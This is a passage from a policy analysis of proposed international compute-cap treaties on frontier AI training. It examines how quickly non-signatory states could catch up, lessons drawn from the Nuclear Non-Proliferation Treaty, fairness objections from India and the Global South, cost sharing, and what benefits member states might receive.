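At 2025 prices, the chips needed to match the leaders would cost about $1 billion at the start of this period and about $10 million at the end. The developer would also be buying chips in the meantime, so the last column of the table assumes it doubles its capacity every year. This makes the wait much shorter.

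| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years to catch up through better algorithms alone | Years if the developer also doubles its chips each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 4-fold | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 5-fold | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which Scher and colleagues cite. It estimates that the compute needed halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A hundredfold fall takes between six and seven halvings, so it could take 2.8 to 7.8 years. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed a faster rate, about fourfold a year.

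Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as models get larger. Small models improved much more slowly than the usual average suggests. A developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute might therefore get less out of each new algorithm than the leaders would, which is a reason to expect latecomers to progress more slowly.

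All these rates apply while American and Chinese laboratories are racing. Those laboratories do much of the research that makes training cheaper, so if a treaty stopped that research as well as their largest runs, the rate would presumably fall for everyone, which makes the 1.5-fold row more relevant than it first appears. If the treaty limited only compute, however, researchers in both countries would have a strong reason to look for methods that use less of it, and outsiders could use whatever they published.

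Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A similar discovery in a country outside the deal could use up most of the couple of years at once, perhaps with little warning.

### Starting from someone else's model

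A latecomer could start from an open-weight model, whereas the calculation assumes that it trains one from scratch. Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as using open-source AI to win over the rest of the world. In cyber capabilities, the best open model is only about half a year behind the closed ones.

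If a deal between the two leading states took effect tomorrow, every other country could still download the last open model released before it. Only developers that already have large clusters, such as a well-funded company in the Gulf or Europe, could continue training from that model. They would have to pay for the further training but could skip most of the earlier training, which would save them from spending two years catching up.

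Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how few resources this can take. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then trained smaller open models on them. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard American high-school mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1.

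If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, they came to 4 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, one pass through them takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of MIRI's monitoring threshold. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization could do it in a day and a half. This estimate covers only the last step, because the small model had already been through its compute-intensive initial training. But a country could download that initial model too.

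Distillation is much better for catching up than for getting ahead, because a student model learns to imitate its teacher and generally needs some other source of improvement to surpass it. If the two leaders had stopped at a safe level, distillation would mostly spread that level to more countries. It would become a problem if a developer reached that level cheaply and still had the chips and money to go further.

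Limits on the leading states alone could do a lot of good, but probably for only two to five years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, for which a deal between two countries can only be a beginning. They expect the deal to attract nearly all other states through benefits, the two countries' influence and, if necessary, sanctions. Someone who thinks a few years would be enough to make AI safe has much less reason to insist on including every state.

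### A treaty with some developers outside

Finke considers an intermediate case in which China and the members of NATO sign a treaty with a compute cap, while some countries with weaker but still significant AI programs stay out. Finke calls this scenario pessimistic because AI could endanger everyone, so the signatories would press the others to join, and every state that could host frontier development would probably sign. Finke uses the scenario to test whether a treaty could survive if some of those states didn't.

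The group is an odd choice for an argument about compute-rich states. NATO has 32 members, including some, such as Albania and Montenegro, with hardly any AI industry. India and the United Arab Emirates are not members. Neither are Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so the scenario, read literally, leaves out three of the most important countries in the chip supply chain.

Finke's treaty would last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it lapse. Any member could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

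Finke bases the four months in the withdrawal clause on a hypothetical race with a country outside the treaty. That country has bought enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data center so far is about four months, so the members would have time to leave the treaty and stay ahead. Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no such country existed.

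Leaving weaker developers out spares them any duties, but under this clause a single outsider could end the restraint of all the members just by starting to build. The members would then be racing again, and the outsider would be worse off than if everyone had stayed under the cap.

How soon members would have grounds to withdraw depends on the cap. Finke assumes a limit of roughly what one American data center contributes to a current frontier run, which few outsiders could afford to match. With MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, an outsider would need about 325 H100s. Several countries outside the treaty already own far more than that, so with a cap this low, a small group of members would have grounds to withdraw on the first day.

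### Starting without the leaders

Reversing the usual order, one proposed agreement would begin with middle powers. It assumes that neither the United States nor China will cooperate at first, so other countries form a coalition to pressure them. The agreement takes effect once its signatories account for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, signatories have no burdensome obligations, so a government can sign early without facing retaliation alone.

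Once the treaty took effect, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing some AI services from them. Countries that pursued dangerous research outside an agreed verification system would face penalties that rose in fixed steps, from tighter export controls to a full economic embargo. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. The verification system could be the one in the MIRI agreement, with the same limits for every country that joined. Leading states would face more pressure to sign but would not have a special class of membership.

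The population condition is more restrictive than the GDP condition, and it would prevent a group of rich democracies from putting the agreement into force alone. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan together produce roughly a quarter of world GDP at market exchange rates but have only about 8% of the world's people. Adding India would take them well past the population threshold. Without India, they would need something like Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico together.

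The trigger's conditions on GDP and population don't measure power over AI. A coalition could meet both without Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands, but its export controls on chips would then have little effect. With those four, it could seriously damage American and Chinese AI companies. A better trigger might add a condition about chip supply.

Forethought is much more pessimistic about what middle powers can do. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and advises countries like the UK, Japan and South Korea not to build their own frontier models, because catching up with the United States seems very hard. In its view, they should support the United States against China and bargain for access to American AI. If the United States refused, they should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. They could also demand a pause, but Forethought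 warns that the United States might say no, since a country that thinks the risk is low would give up a lot by stopping.

Forethought's analysis, in which middle powers can't catch up, assumes that the United States keeps advancing. Scher and colleagues consider what happens after the United States stops and the gap begins to close. A country that is hopelessly behind during the race could draw level within a few years of a halt. Forethought's analysis therefore doesn't show that a treaty could bind only the leaders without middle powers signing.

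The coalition's main weakness is that it would have to form early, while the danger still seemed remote to many of the governments it needed. Its supporters acknowledge that economic pressure might fail once a superpower believed superintelligence was close, because that superpower might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at permanent dominance. The two leading states, by contrast, could reduce the risk on the day they signed an agreement, because they could stop most of the large training runs themselves.

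These two approaches can be combined, and the NPT grew out of something like both. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to an international disarmament committee. The drafts had no article on disarmament. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons pressed for one, and the two superpowers added what became Article VI.

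## Fairness objections from the Global South and the replies to them

Many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT expected Article VI to make the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states temporary. That division has lasted 56 years, and critics in the Global South expect a division between states in an AI treaty to last too. They also argue that the countries creating the risk should pay to reduce it, that limits on compute would close a path to development, and that most states would have to obey rules they had no part in writing.

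Governments and scholars usually raise these objections about AI governance in general, so applying them to a particular training cap takes some inference. Some of the most specific complaints about the drafts come from the drafters. Forethought, for example, conceded that the group of founders it proposed was unjust to most of the world.

### India and "nuclear apartheid"

In 1965, the UN General Assembly asked for a non-proliferation treaty that would balance the duties of countries with and without nuclear weapons. India called that year for a treaty that did not discriminate. It was particularly concerned because China had attacked it in 1962 and tested a bomb in October 1964. The treaty's cutoff date put China among the nuclear-weapon states and left India out. India refused to sign in 1968, tested a device in 1974 and carried out five more tests in May 1998.

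Jaswant Singh (1998), then a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended India's 1998 nuclear tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that if nuclear weapons made five countries safer, they should make India safer too. Many other countries had an ally's nuclear protection, but India had sought it in the 1960s without success. The NPT's members made this inequality permanent when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Singh called it "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" and said India wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for everyone.

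Some South Asian writers rejected the case Singh made for his government. In *India has shot itself in the head*, Bidwai (1998) described the refusal of 1968 as principled but argued that the tests had made India less secure. Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, dismissed the talk of apartheid as an excuse and pointed out that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent".

These critics thought a treaty could be discriminatory without giving an excluded country a good reason to build the weapon. The same reasoning applies to AI. If superintelligence would endanger everyone, a country that a treaty treated unfairly would have good reason to demand a better treaty, but not to build superintelligence.

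### The duty to disarm

Article VI obliges members to pursue negotiations but does not explicitly require them to finish. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must also bring negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion. According to Jaswant Singh, all the other nuclear-weapon states decried the opinion.

The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The United States and Russia made most of those cuts, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. All five nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons, which matters more to critics than the number of warheads.

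The first draft at the 2026 review conference stated the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. According to the United Nations, that principle was gone from the last draft, along with criticism of states that were modernizing and expanding their arsenals. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five worked together to remove specific commitments, even though they disagreed about much else. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the five, since many other members had shown it.

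The immediate cause of the conference's failure was a dispute over Iran rather than disarmament. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over regional disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) nonetheless blames both the war in Iran and the unwillingness of the five nuclear-weapon states to talk seriously about disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, warned the five that they were wrong to expect others to keep their non-proliferation promises regardless.

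So far, most non-nuclear states have kept their commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and not over the disarmament obligation in Article VI. But resentment over slow disarmament has had other effects. Brazil's 2008 defense strategy ruled out accepting further non-proliferation restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Brazil has not signed the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Non-nuclear states also wrote a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. By October 2025, 95 states had signed it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

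An unfair treaty can evidently last for decades, but its members may refuse to make it stricter. Such a refusal would be a bigger problem for a compute treaty than it has been for the NPT, because members would have to keep lowering the compute cap as algorithms improved, while a bomb still needs roughly as much plutonium as it did in 1970.

### Would a compute treaty repeat the NPT?

The objection that a treaty would make today's lead permanent rests on three premises, all of which are true of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): the leading states have something valuable, the treaty lets them keep it, and other states can never lawfully get it.

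The best reply is that a uniform cap restricts the leaders first. Under the NPT, the other states gave up nuclear weapons immediately, while the five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate about theirs later. Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese companies would stop their largest training runs as soon as the cap applied, so other states would not have to wait for the leaders to keep a promise. This reply is strong for future training, provided that inspectors can check the leaders' data centers and the leaders cannot raise the cap on their own.

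The reply does not cover models that were trained before a treaty and kept afterward. It also does not work for a plan such as Forethought's, in which a few founders control a project that can train models above the limit for everyone else.

Making the treaty temporary would not entirely solve the problem either. When the halt ended, the United States and China would probably still have the largest data centers and the most experienced researchers, so they would restart ahead of everyone else. Other countries might have narrowed the gap by then, but only if the treaty had let them keep accumulating chips.

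India would also object that, under the MIRI agreement, an Indian laboratory would need a Chinese inspector's written approval to train a model above the monitoring threshold, while a Chinese laboratory would not need India's. India refused to sign the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave China a higher status, and it seems very unlikely to accept this agreement.

### Who should carry the burden

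The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which made the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities famous, assigns more responsibility to rich countries because their societies put more pressure on the environment and because they have more money and technology. People who apply the principle to AI argue that companies in a few countries create most of the risk and collect most of the profit, and that those who create a danger or profit from it should pay to reduce it.

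The claims about who trains frontier AI and who profits from it are broadly true today. But the countries that create the risk are not always the ones that profit from it or can best afford to pay. The United States and China train most of the frontier models. Taiwan and the Netherlands earn a great deal from the chips without training any frontier models, while Norway is very rich but does little of either. Negotiators would have to decide which of these criteria matters most before a treaty could require any country to pay.

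AI also differs from climate change. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so old emissions still do harm, and rich countries arguably owe a debt for them. Countries can also divide the emissions that remain, with a larger share for those that have used less. But if a single training run above some level could cause a global catastrophe, there is no safe quantity of such runs to divide. Although the leaders' past conduct is a reason for them to pay more, it doesn't justify letting anyone else conduct a dangerous run.

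The principle therefore supports unequal costs much better than unequal caps. Both drafts connected with MIRI partly apply it to costs, since one would charge only the council members and the other would charge rich countries more. A stricter version would charge countries according to their compute. The table divides a $500 million budget first by the UN's scale, on which the United States pays 22% and China about 20%. It then divides the same budget by each country's share of the compute in Epoch AI's survey of large clusters, which covered only part of the world's chips.

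| Who pays | On the UN's scale | In proportion to compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $110 million | $375 million |
| China | $100 million | $75 million |
| All other countries | $290 million | $50 million |

Charging states by compute would shift most of the cost onto the United States, which creates most of the risk. It would also reduce what China pays, and the US government might find that harder to accept than the size of its own bill.

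Climate policy shows what can happen when a leading state thinks a treaty's burden is unfair. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries without also requiring commitments from developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted a few months later, had those terms, and the United States never ratified it. China, which had no binding target under the protocol, became the world's largest emitter around 2006. The agreement was defensible on grounds of historical responsibility, but it did not bind either of the two largest emitters.

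An AI treaty that divided countries by income could fail in the same way. A treaty that capped everyone and placed heavier obligations on the leading states would be easier to defend in Washington, because the country with the heaviest obligations would at least know that its main rival had stopped too.

### China as a leading state and a developing country

China uses the language of differentiated responsibility against the United States. According to Flatoff and Kimball, Chinese disarmament official Sun Xiaobo told the 2026 NPT conference that the United States had "special and primary responsibilities" because it had the most nuclear weapons, and accused it of trying to pass those duties to others. But China also worked with the other four nuclear-weapon states to keep their own commitments vague.

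In October 2023, the Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for equal rules for all countries and a stronger voice for developing ones. It counts China as a developing country, yet China would hold half of the council seats under the MIRI agreement.

China argues that the states with the largest nuclear arsenals should disarm first. Applied consistently to AI, that argument would require the United States to act first and China second, well before India or Brazil. But if a treaty gave lighter obligations to every country that describes itself as developing, China would qualify and might have lighter obligations than Portugal.

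Poorer countries have a strong interest in preventing China from claiming the easier terms for developing countries, because the United States would be much less likely to agree to those terms if China could claim them. Kenya, for example, could then lose its extra time for paperwork. The best reply to the fairness objection in China's case is that compute, not income, should determine which states have the heavier duties. China's lower income per person could still count in its favor when members divide the budget.

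### A UN vote on an unequal duty

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on Resolution 80/23, which concerns human control of nuclear weapons when states use AI in their command systems. The resolution is useful evidence because it is one of the few UN texts on AI that ask more of some countries than of others, though it does not bind states and its subject is not closely related to frontier training.

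The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control over nuclear command in general (paragraph 1), but urges only "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies on this and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out (paragraph 2).

The vote was 118 in favor and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. So none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted in favor.

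Countries in the Global South split on the vote. Mexico had proposed the text, and Egypt thanked Mexico for its leadership, but Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against the text.

India (2025) explained its abstention to the Assembly's disarmament committee in November, after the committee voted on the text. It agreed that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, and it did not complain about unequal duties. But it called the subject very complex, thought AI might also improve nuclear command, and did not want states to stigmatize a whole technology.

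In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026), who used to work for India's foreign ministry, attributes India's abstention to concern about "asymmetric obligations" and about nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. That would fit India's history, but it is Ballawar's interpretation, not the reason India gave. If "nuclear-weapon States" means what it does in the NPT, the second paragraph does not apply to India.

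Commenting on another resolution in the same statement, India supported a call for the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to negotiate arms control. It also said that it recognized no safeguards obligations beyond those in its existing agreement with the IAEA and the protocol to it. India evidently doesn't object to every unequal duty. It may well take a similar view of compute, supporting stricter requirements for the United States and China but opposing new inspections in India.

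Some people in the Global South want much stricter limits on the leading developers. In September 2025, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN a call for governments to agree on enforceable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. These limits would be the same everywhere, but only the most advanced developers are close to crossing many of them. People who hold this view think that it is unfair for a few companies to impose a risk on everyone else and that strict limits would reduce that risk.

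### Limits on compute and development

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, says AI is "first and foremost a development issue" for countries of the Global South (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Two Indian officials, Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, have argued that wider access to compute would help these countries go from "AI takers" to "AI makers" (The Statesman, *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology*).

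This objection counts against a training cap only if countries need large models of their own, imported or downloaded models are a poor substitute, and the treaty is what stops them from training their own. The general claim that compute is useful is not enough to show this.

Most low-income countries are held back in AI by obstacles other than the cap, and a treaty would leave most of these obstacles unchanged. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, and they describe shortages of data centers, trained researchers and text in local languages. At the 2025 Paris AI summit, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi similarly said that many countries lack computing power, talent, data and money (Uribe Terán, 2025, *The AI Race*).

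A cap of 10^24 FLOP would also leave room for fairly large models. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest model that a developer could train under the cap by this rule has N parameters, where

6 × N × 20N = 10^24

so N is about 91 billion, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. That is a serious national model, and far more text than exists in most African languages. It would be a long way behind the frontier, though, and under both MIRI-related drafts its developer would need approval to train it.

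The reply that most states are far from any cap fails for India. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026) reports that India's government aims to have 100,000 AI chips by the end of 2026. If those were all H100s running together at 40% utilization, they would reach the cap in seven hours and 10^26 FLOP in a month. Many of India's chips are less powerful, and many users share them, but the cap would still restrict what India could do with the chips it is buying.

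The reply may also soon stop being true elsewhere. A country with 100 H100s that doubled its stock each year could, in less than two years, have enough to reach the cap in a three-month run. It would not need the newest hardware either. *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a conference paper that argues against using the NPT as a model, points out that developers can train AI on chips that are nearly a decade old. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, has about an eighth of the H100's peak speed, so about 2,600 of them could do the same run.

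Some people in India don't think the country should try to match the leaders' compute. An essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues recommends gaining leverage over the supply chain, for example in packaging and testing processors. If the essay is right, a cap on training would harm India less than the country's compute target suggests, and India would have more bargaining power over the terms of a treaty.

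In one respect, the objection is stronger for AI than for nuclear technology. The NPT could offer a right to nuclear power because a reactor is not a bomb, although some equipment can serve both. A large general-purpose model could help doctors and engineers while also having the abilities that worry the drafters, so a treaty cannot promise unlimited peaceful use of such a model.

For India, then, the better reply is that a catastrophe would reach it too. A government could weigh this roughly as follows:

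the treaty is worth joining if (reduction in the chance of catastrophe) × (what the country would lose in one) > cost of the limits

If a treaty lowered the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points, a country should be willing to give up as much as a twentieth of what it would lose in that catastrophe. Few plausible estimates of the cost of a training cap are that high. If the treaty lowered the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the cap could easily cost more than the reduction in risk was worth, and a country where most people are poor has more to lose by delaying growth.

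So the reply depends on governments believing that the risk is large, and many have shown little sign that they do. The declaration from the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, which 92 countries endorsed, did not contain the word "safety". Twenty-eight countries endorsed the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, which referred to AI safety 15 times. The United States had also turned against that language, so the change did not come only from the Global South. A working group in New Delhi did propose a shared collection of safety tests for developing countries.

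A government that agrees the risk from AI is real could still object to a treaty's terms. A treaty can benefit every country but divide the gains unfairly, and a country that needs the agreement still has a right to bargain over it.

### Rules that other countries wrote

In 2024, the UN estimated that the members of the G7, a group of rich industrialized democracies, were the only states party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none. Chesterman (2026), who was the principal researcher for the UN body behind the estimate, cites it in *Architecture Without an Architect?*

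Okolo and Raji complain that poorer countries end up following frameworks designed for other places, such as the EU's AI Act. In a foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme writes that global standards should be "negotiated rather than inherited". In a second foreword, Vilas Dhar argues that many governments in the Global South have the legal skill to regulate AI but lack bargaining power over technology they depend on and cannot replace.

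This objection to a treaty assumes that people should have a say in the rules that bind them, and that most countries would have no real say. One reply is that a treaty binds only the states that sign it. This is a good reply when refusing to sign has few consequences. It is much weaker if, as MIRI expects, the coalition would impose sanctions on countries that stayed out, and weaker still for a country that could not buy chips without joining.

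India has made a similar complaint before. Negotiators of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests decided that it could not take effect until 44 named countries had ratified it, including India, which had already refused. Jaswant Singh called the clause coercive and said it broke the rule against imposing treaty obligations on a country without its consent. This legal argument was doubtful, since the clause gave India a veto and no duties. The treaty is still not in force.

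The MIRI agreement would come closer to breaking that rule. It would let members attack a superintelligence project as a last resort. If they did so in a country that had not signed, they would be enforcing a prohibition it had never accepted.

Giving every country a vote would answer much of the objection, and the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website goes furthest toward this. But a vote after the treaty is in force does not give a country a part in writing it. *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that much of the Global South was "forcefully silenced" when countries negotiated the NPT. That is too strong, since Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico and Nigeria all sat on the committee that discussed the drafts. Those countries could improve the text, as Mexico did with Article VI, but they could not stop the two superpowers from dividing members into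 two classes.

The paper is more convincing when it argues that African governments would be harder to ignore now, partly because the chip industry needs minerals from the continent. But those minerals give African governments far less leverage than Taiwan has.

Developing countries had a place to speak at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew delegations from 163 countries to Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found growing agreement on the need to close gaps in computing power, skills and infrastructure. The South Centre said in its statement that a handful of large economies could not decide AI governance alone. Two networks of civil-society groups from developing countries wanted the Dialogue to redress injustices in how companies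 develop AI (Third World Network). Costa Rica suggested a narrower goal for 2027 that included shared terms and compatible systems for reporting incidents.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the Dialogue can't impose limits on the United States or China. Those two governments could impose limits on themselves, but other countries have no seat in their talks. The New Delhi summit brought everyone together under an Indian chair, and both the United States and China endorsed the result, though it was easy to endorse. In Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, Marília Maciel argues that the result's cautious, non-binding wording showed a retreat from even modest collective ambition. She also notes that India, while speaking for a more inclusive order, joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI and supply chains.

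Supporters of a treaty could reply that no country has a right to endanger all the others, so a ban on building superintelligence does not need everyone's consent. If the danger is as great as the drafters believe, this argument seems right. But it justifies only the ban, and doesn't settle how much compute a laboratory can use before it must report a run, which research the treaty restricts, or who sits on the council. Other countries could help decide all of these without making anyone less safe.

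## What non-leading states would receive in return

A non-leading state that joined one of the proposed compute treaties would give up large training runs and open its data centers to inspectors. In exchange, the drafts and related papers offer AI chips for permitted uses, access to existing models, technical help, money, security, and exemptions for fields such as medicine. Members could hold the leading states to very little of this. Under the two drafts connected with MIRI, a member would mostly get permission to buy and use AI technology, but nobody would have to supply it.

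Scher and colleagues quote the NPT's preamble on sharing the benefits of nuclear technology, and their own preamble includes the phrase "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has the same line, but none of its 15 articles makes preserving that access a duty. The NPT went further, at least on paper, because its promise of help with peaceful nuclear energy is in an operative article, Article IV.

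| Offer | Website draft | MIRI agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | The agency presumes approval of sales between members, but nobody has to sell | Same |
| Existing models | Members may keep using them, but owners need not share | Same |
| Exemptions for medicine and similar uses | The council may grant them by a two-thirds vote | The technical body may grant them, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
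| Technical help | Members may pay for it voluntarily | An inducement only |
| Money | Compulsory dues pay for the agency | Council members pay for the technical body, so other members owe nothing |
| Security | No guarantee | An inducement only |

The incentives for joining come from the commentary around the MIRI agreement. Scher and colleagues write that the coalition could attract members by offering security and access to AI infrastructure. MIRI suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. It also says the coalition would fund safer research jobs for former AI developers, but these would mostly benefit people in the leading states, where most of those developers work.

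### Chips for members, but few machines to make them

Under Article VI of the website draft, the agency presumes that it will approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to non-members. A member that wants to buy machines for making AI chips gets no presumption of approval, and the agency has to assess the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or leave the treaty.

Because chips go out of date, a country that imports them would lose computing power over time if it left the treaty. A country with its own chip factory could leave and supply itself, which the rule on chipmaking machines is meant to prevent. Under the rule, Kenya could run hospital software on imported chips while production stayed in Taiwan, South Korea and the few other places that have it now.

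This makes sense as enforcement, but it requires an agency to predict whether a government will still want to be in the treaty ten years later, and the draft gives no criteria. Countries that already have factories would not have to pass the test for the machines they own.

The MIRI agreement requires American and Chinese consent for these sales, both within a country and between countries. Read literally, it would let China stop an American factory from buying an American chipmaking machine, and let the United States stop China from buying Dutch ones. China has more to lose because its chip industry is still catching up.

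Members could trade ordinary chips, and the machines for making them, without restriction. But the same lithography and etching machines can often make both ordinary and AI chips. Tata Electronics and the Taiwanese company PSMC planned India's first large commercial chip factory for 28-nanometer and older processes, which are far less advanced than the 4-to-6-nanometer processes that TSMC uses for AI chips. An annex would have to specify whether such a factory could upgrade its machines later.

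The presumption in favor of chip sales is also weaker than it sounds, because it binds only the agency. The United States could keep its own export controls on another member without breaking the treaty, and a supplier could charge any price. A real right to chips would need a further clause, such as one barring members from refusing export licenses for declared civilian uses.

Chips would be useful even if their owner could never train a large model. A model uses about two FLOP per parameter to produce one token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A thousand H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could produce about 700,000 tokens a second, or 60 billion a day. If each person used 5,000 tokens a day and demand were spread evenly, that would serve 12 million people. The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices.

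### Sharing benefits without spreading dangerous capabilities

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would handle both assistance and inspections, as the IAEA does. The IAEA's statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance serves no military purpose. Besides its work on safeguards, Belfield's agency would promote research and share benefits. This could mean help with skills and computing infrastructure, as well as joint projects for public goods.

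A government that expects help from an agency has a reason to let the agency's inspectors in. But the agency would add to its own work, because it would have to inspect every cluster it helped to build.

Belfield's plan is much more developed on safeguards than on benefits. Its five phases for building the agency run from the first model evaluations to trial inspections of data centers, and none sets up a benefit program. Belfield mentions French proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France and other backers launched a foundation called Current AI with an initial $400 million. They did not tie the money to any limit on training, so it is closer to ordinary aid than to compensation for accepting limits.

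*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things leading states could share: resources for developing AI (such as chips and data), access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. GovAI, the research center that published the report, describes one way to share the money, an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends internationally.

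The choice of benefits involves a trade-off between safety and independence. Chips and training methods do most to help a country develop its own AI, but they could also help it develop something dangerous. Access to a model on a foreign server is easier to supervise, but the foreign owner keeps control. Money does not spread dangerous capabilities by itself, but a country that receives only money still depends on others for the technology. A government that mainly wants growth might happily take the money, but one that wants to be an "AI maker", as the two Indian officials put it, probably would not.

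*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, tries to combine sharing AI's economic gains and transferring technology, with training for local staff, with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access "under conditions of safety", so a state would have no claim to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

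Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) gives more practical examples from a workshop. A shared public service could offer open models, multilingual datasets, and computing credits. Patent pools and cheaper licenses could widen access to proprietary models, as they did for some medicines. These ideas fit quite well with a treaty that sets a low training cap. If the cap kept new models safe, developers could release them without spreading anything dangerous. It would be harder to decide whether to release larger models from before the treaty.

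Leading states might share benefits out of self-interest. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends that the United States trade economic aid, monitored access to frontier models and security assurances for other countries' commitments, and cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that this kind of exchange could reinforce American dominance and do little for the autonomy of poorer countries. Both could be right, because self-interest makes the United States more likely to deliver something but also more likely to choose benefits it could later withdraw.

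### Nuclear help and the ozone fund

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, treats the NPT as both the model for an AI bargain and a warning. Many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers never fully delivered on Article IV. Stauffacher concludes that an AI equivalent would be credible only if access were "real, funded, and early".

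The figures give the complaint some support. The IAEA mainly helps members through its Technical Cooperation Fund, which had a target of around €90 million a year in the early 2020s and supported projects in about 150 countries and territories. That is roughly €600,000 per country each year, or the price of about 20 H100 chips. Members must pay for the IAEA's regular budget, which covers inspections, but they contribute to the fund voluntarily. The website draft would repeat this arrangement, with compulsory dues for its own agency and voluntary payments for helping members use safe AI.

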